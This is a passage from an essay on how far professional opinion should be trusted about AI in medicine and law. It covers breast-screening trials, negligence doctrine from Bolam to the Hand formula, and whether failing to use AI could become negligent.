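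Still, the trial shows that the usual practice of having two experts read every scan was not the best available. The AI did much of the second reader's job, as aircraft manufacturers hope automation will do the second pilot's. But a radiologist read every scan, so the trial did not test the AI reading scans alone. Hinton's forecast failed because he generalized from one task to a whole occupation. Anyone who uses today's LLMs' diagnosis scores to predict the future of doctors could make the same mistake.

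### How far to trust the experts

A profession's verdict is informative only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors would object to 95% of unfit systems but, having jobs to protect, would also object to 80% of fit ones. For someone who thought a system equally likely to be fit or unfit, hearing that doctors objected would raise the chance that it was unfit to only

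0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

An endorsement would be far more revealing. Doctors would endorse 20% of fit systems and 5% of unfit ones, so after an endorsement the chance that the system was fit would be

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%

By this reasoning, the *JAMA* paper deserves some extra attention because it argues against the interest of its authors' profession. It shouldn't get too much, because any profession of a million people contains dissenters, and Emanuel, who works mainly on health policy, has less to lose than a family doctor.

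The calculation also counts objections as votes and leaves out the reasons for them, which are the most useful thing a professional can offer. Practitioners know parts of the job that no manual records. A nurse may notice that a patient who says he feels fine can't finish a sentence, which a system that receives only typed answers would miss. Practitioners also see failures early. In November 2018, four weeks after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, pilots from the union at American Airlines met Boeing officials and pressed them to fix the MCAS software quickly. The officials did not want to rush, and the second crash came the following March. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards also spotted a dangerous drug that the state's reviewers had left on Doctronic's list.

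These warnings were specific enough to check, and the pilots' and doctors' interests did not affect whether they were true. The same goes for the pilots' claim that a colleague who has just woken up makes a poor backup, which simulator experiments can test. The claim that "AI cannot replace physician judgment" is much harder to test, so an outsider has more reason to discount it.

Experience can also mislead when the technology changes quickly. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting world events) were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted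 that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

A lawyer who tried a chatbot in 2023 and gave up on it therefore probably has an outdated impression of the technology. But test scores and company revenue, which Todd's review covers, are easier to measure than rare disasters in a clinic. Hinton's mistake shows that AI can improve as fast as its enthusiasts expect while the occupation it threatens keeps growing.

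### How custom becomes law

Professional opinion matters in court even when it is mistaken, because courts judge negligence against the standard of care and rely heavily on practitioners to say what that standard is.

In the leading English case, John Bolam's doctors gave him electric shock treatment in 1954 without a muscle relaxant or any restraint, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether those precautions were wise. Bolam sued and lost in 1957, after the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

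Under this test, a doctor who uses AI and a doctor who refuses to can both be acting properly if each has respectable colleagues who agree. The House of Lords limited the test in 1997, in a case about Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old who suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when he had trouble breathing. It held that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, but it expected this to be rare and accepted the hospital's experts in that case.

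American courts have sometimes gone further. In March 1928 two tugs, one named the *T.J. Hooper*, lost their barges of coal in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the storm warnings, and few tug owners supplied radios. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway. He wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that the courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

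Most American states still let doctors set their own standard in malpractice cases. A court in Washington state made a famous exception in 1974. Eye doctors had not tested a woman in her early thirties for glaucoma until she had lost much of her sight. They showed that the profession did not routinely test people under 40, because so few of them have the disease. The court still found them negligent, because the test was cheap, harmless and easy to give.

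Custom matters less in aviation. American rules require at least two pilots on an airline flight, so an airline could not defend using only one by showing that its competitors did the same.

### When not using AI could be negligent

Hand later turned his reasoning into a formula. In a 1947 case about another barge, he wrote that an owner is careless for omitting a precaution if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L:

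B < P × L

If a precaution only reduces the risk, P should be the size of that reduction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI check costs $1 per prescription, including the doctor's time spent on false alarms. If it prevents one serious injury per 100,000 prescriptions, and such an injury costs $500,000, the expected saving is $5 per prescription. A doctor who skipped the check would be omitting a precaution worth five times its cost. But if false alarms took up $6 of the doctor's time per prescription, the check would cost more than it saved, so a court would need evidence from real clinics and not just a benchmark score.

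The American Bar Association wrote in Opinion 512 that lawyers may conceivably have to use generative AI one day to do certain tasks competently. If that happens, a lawyer who spends 40 hours searching documents by hand and misses the one that mattered might struggle to justify not using AI.

The doctors' associations are more defensive. Both the AMA and the WMA oppose making AI use a condition of a doctor's licence or pay. The AMA also holds that doctors should not suffer for declining to use AI while validation and standards of care are "in flux". That is sensible for a tool nobody has properly tested. But because the tools keep changing, validation and standards could stay in flux indefinitely, and doctors could use that as an excuse to ignore a tool with excellent evidence behind it. Courts look to professional bodies when they decide what is customary, so the AMA's policy may itself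 delay AI use becoming the standard.

Breast screening is a plausible setting for an early lawsuit over a failure to use AI. A woman whose cancer appeared between screenings could ask the clinic for her old mammogram and have an AI read it. If it flagged the tumour that two radiologists had missed, she would have evidence that AI would have made a difference in her case, which is usually hard to prove about a precaution nobody took. The clinic could reply that the Swedish trial found no clear reduction in such cancers, and that an expert who already knows where the tumour is can always find a system that flags it. A court would probably side with the clinic today.

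Even a successful claim of this kind would only require a doctor to use AI, but that could lead hospitals to do without the doctor. In 2019 Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that once AI diagnoses are clearly better, a doctor who wrongly overrules one will be easy to sue, while a doctor who accepts a wrong one will have a good defence. Doctors would then learn to agree with the AI, and hospitals would see little point in paying them to do so.

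Froomkin and his colleagues worried that nobody would be left to supply independent diagnoses for training and checking later systems. They suggested changing the law to require meaningful human participation. That would preserve the doctor's role, though it wouldn't necessarily improve the diagnoses. Before passing such a law, a legislature would need trials measuring how many serious errors doctors catch. The professional bodies are well placed to organise them.
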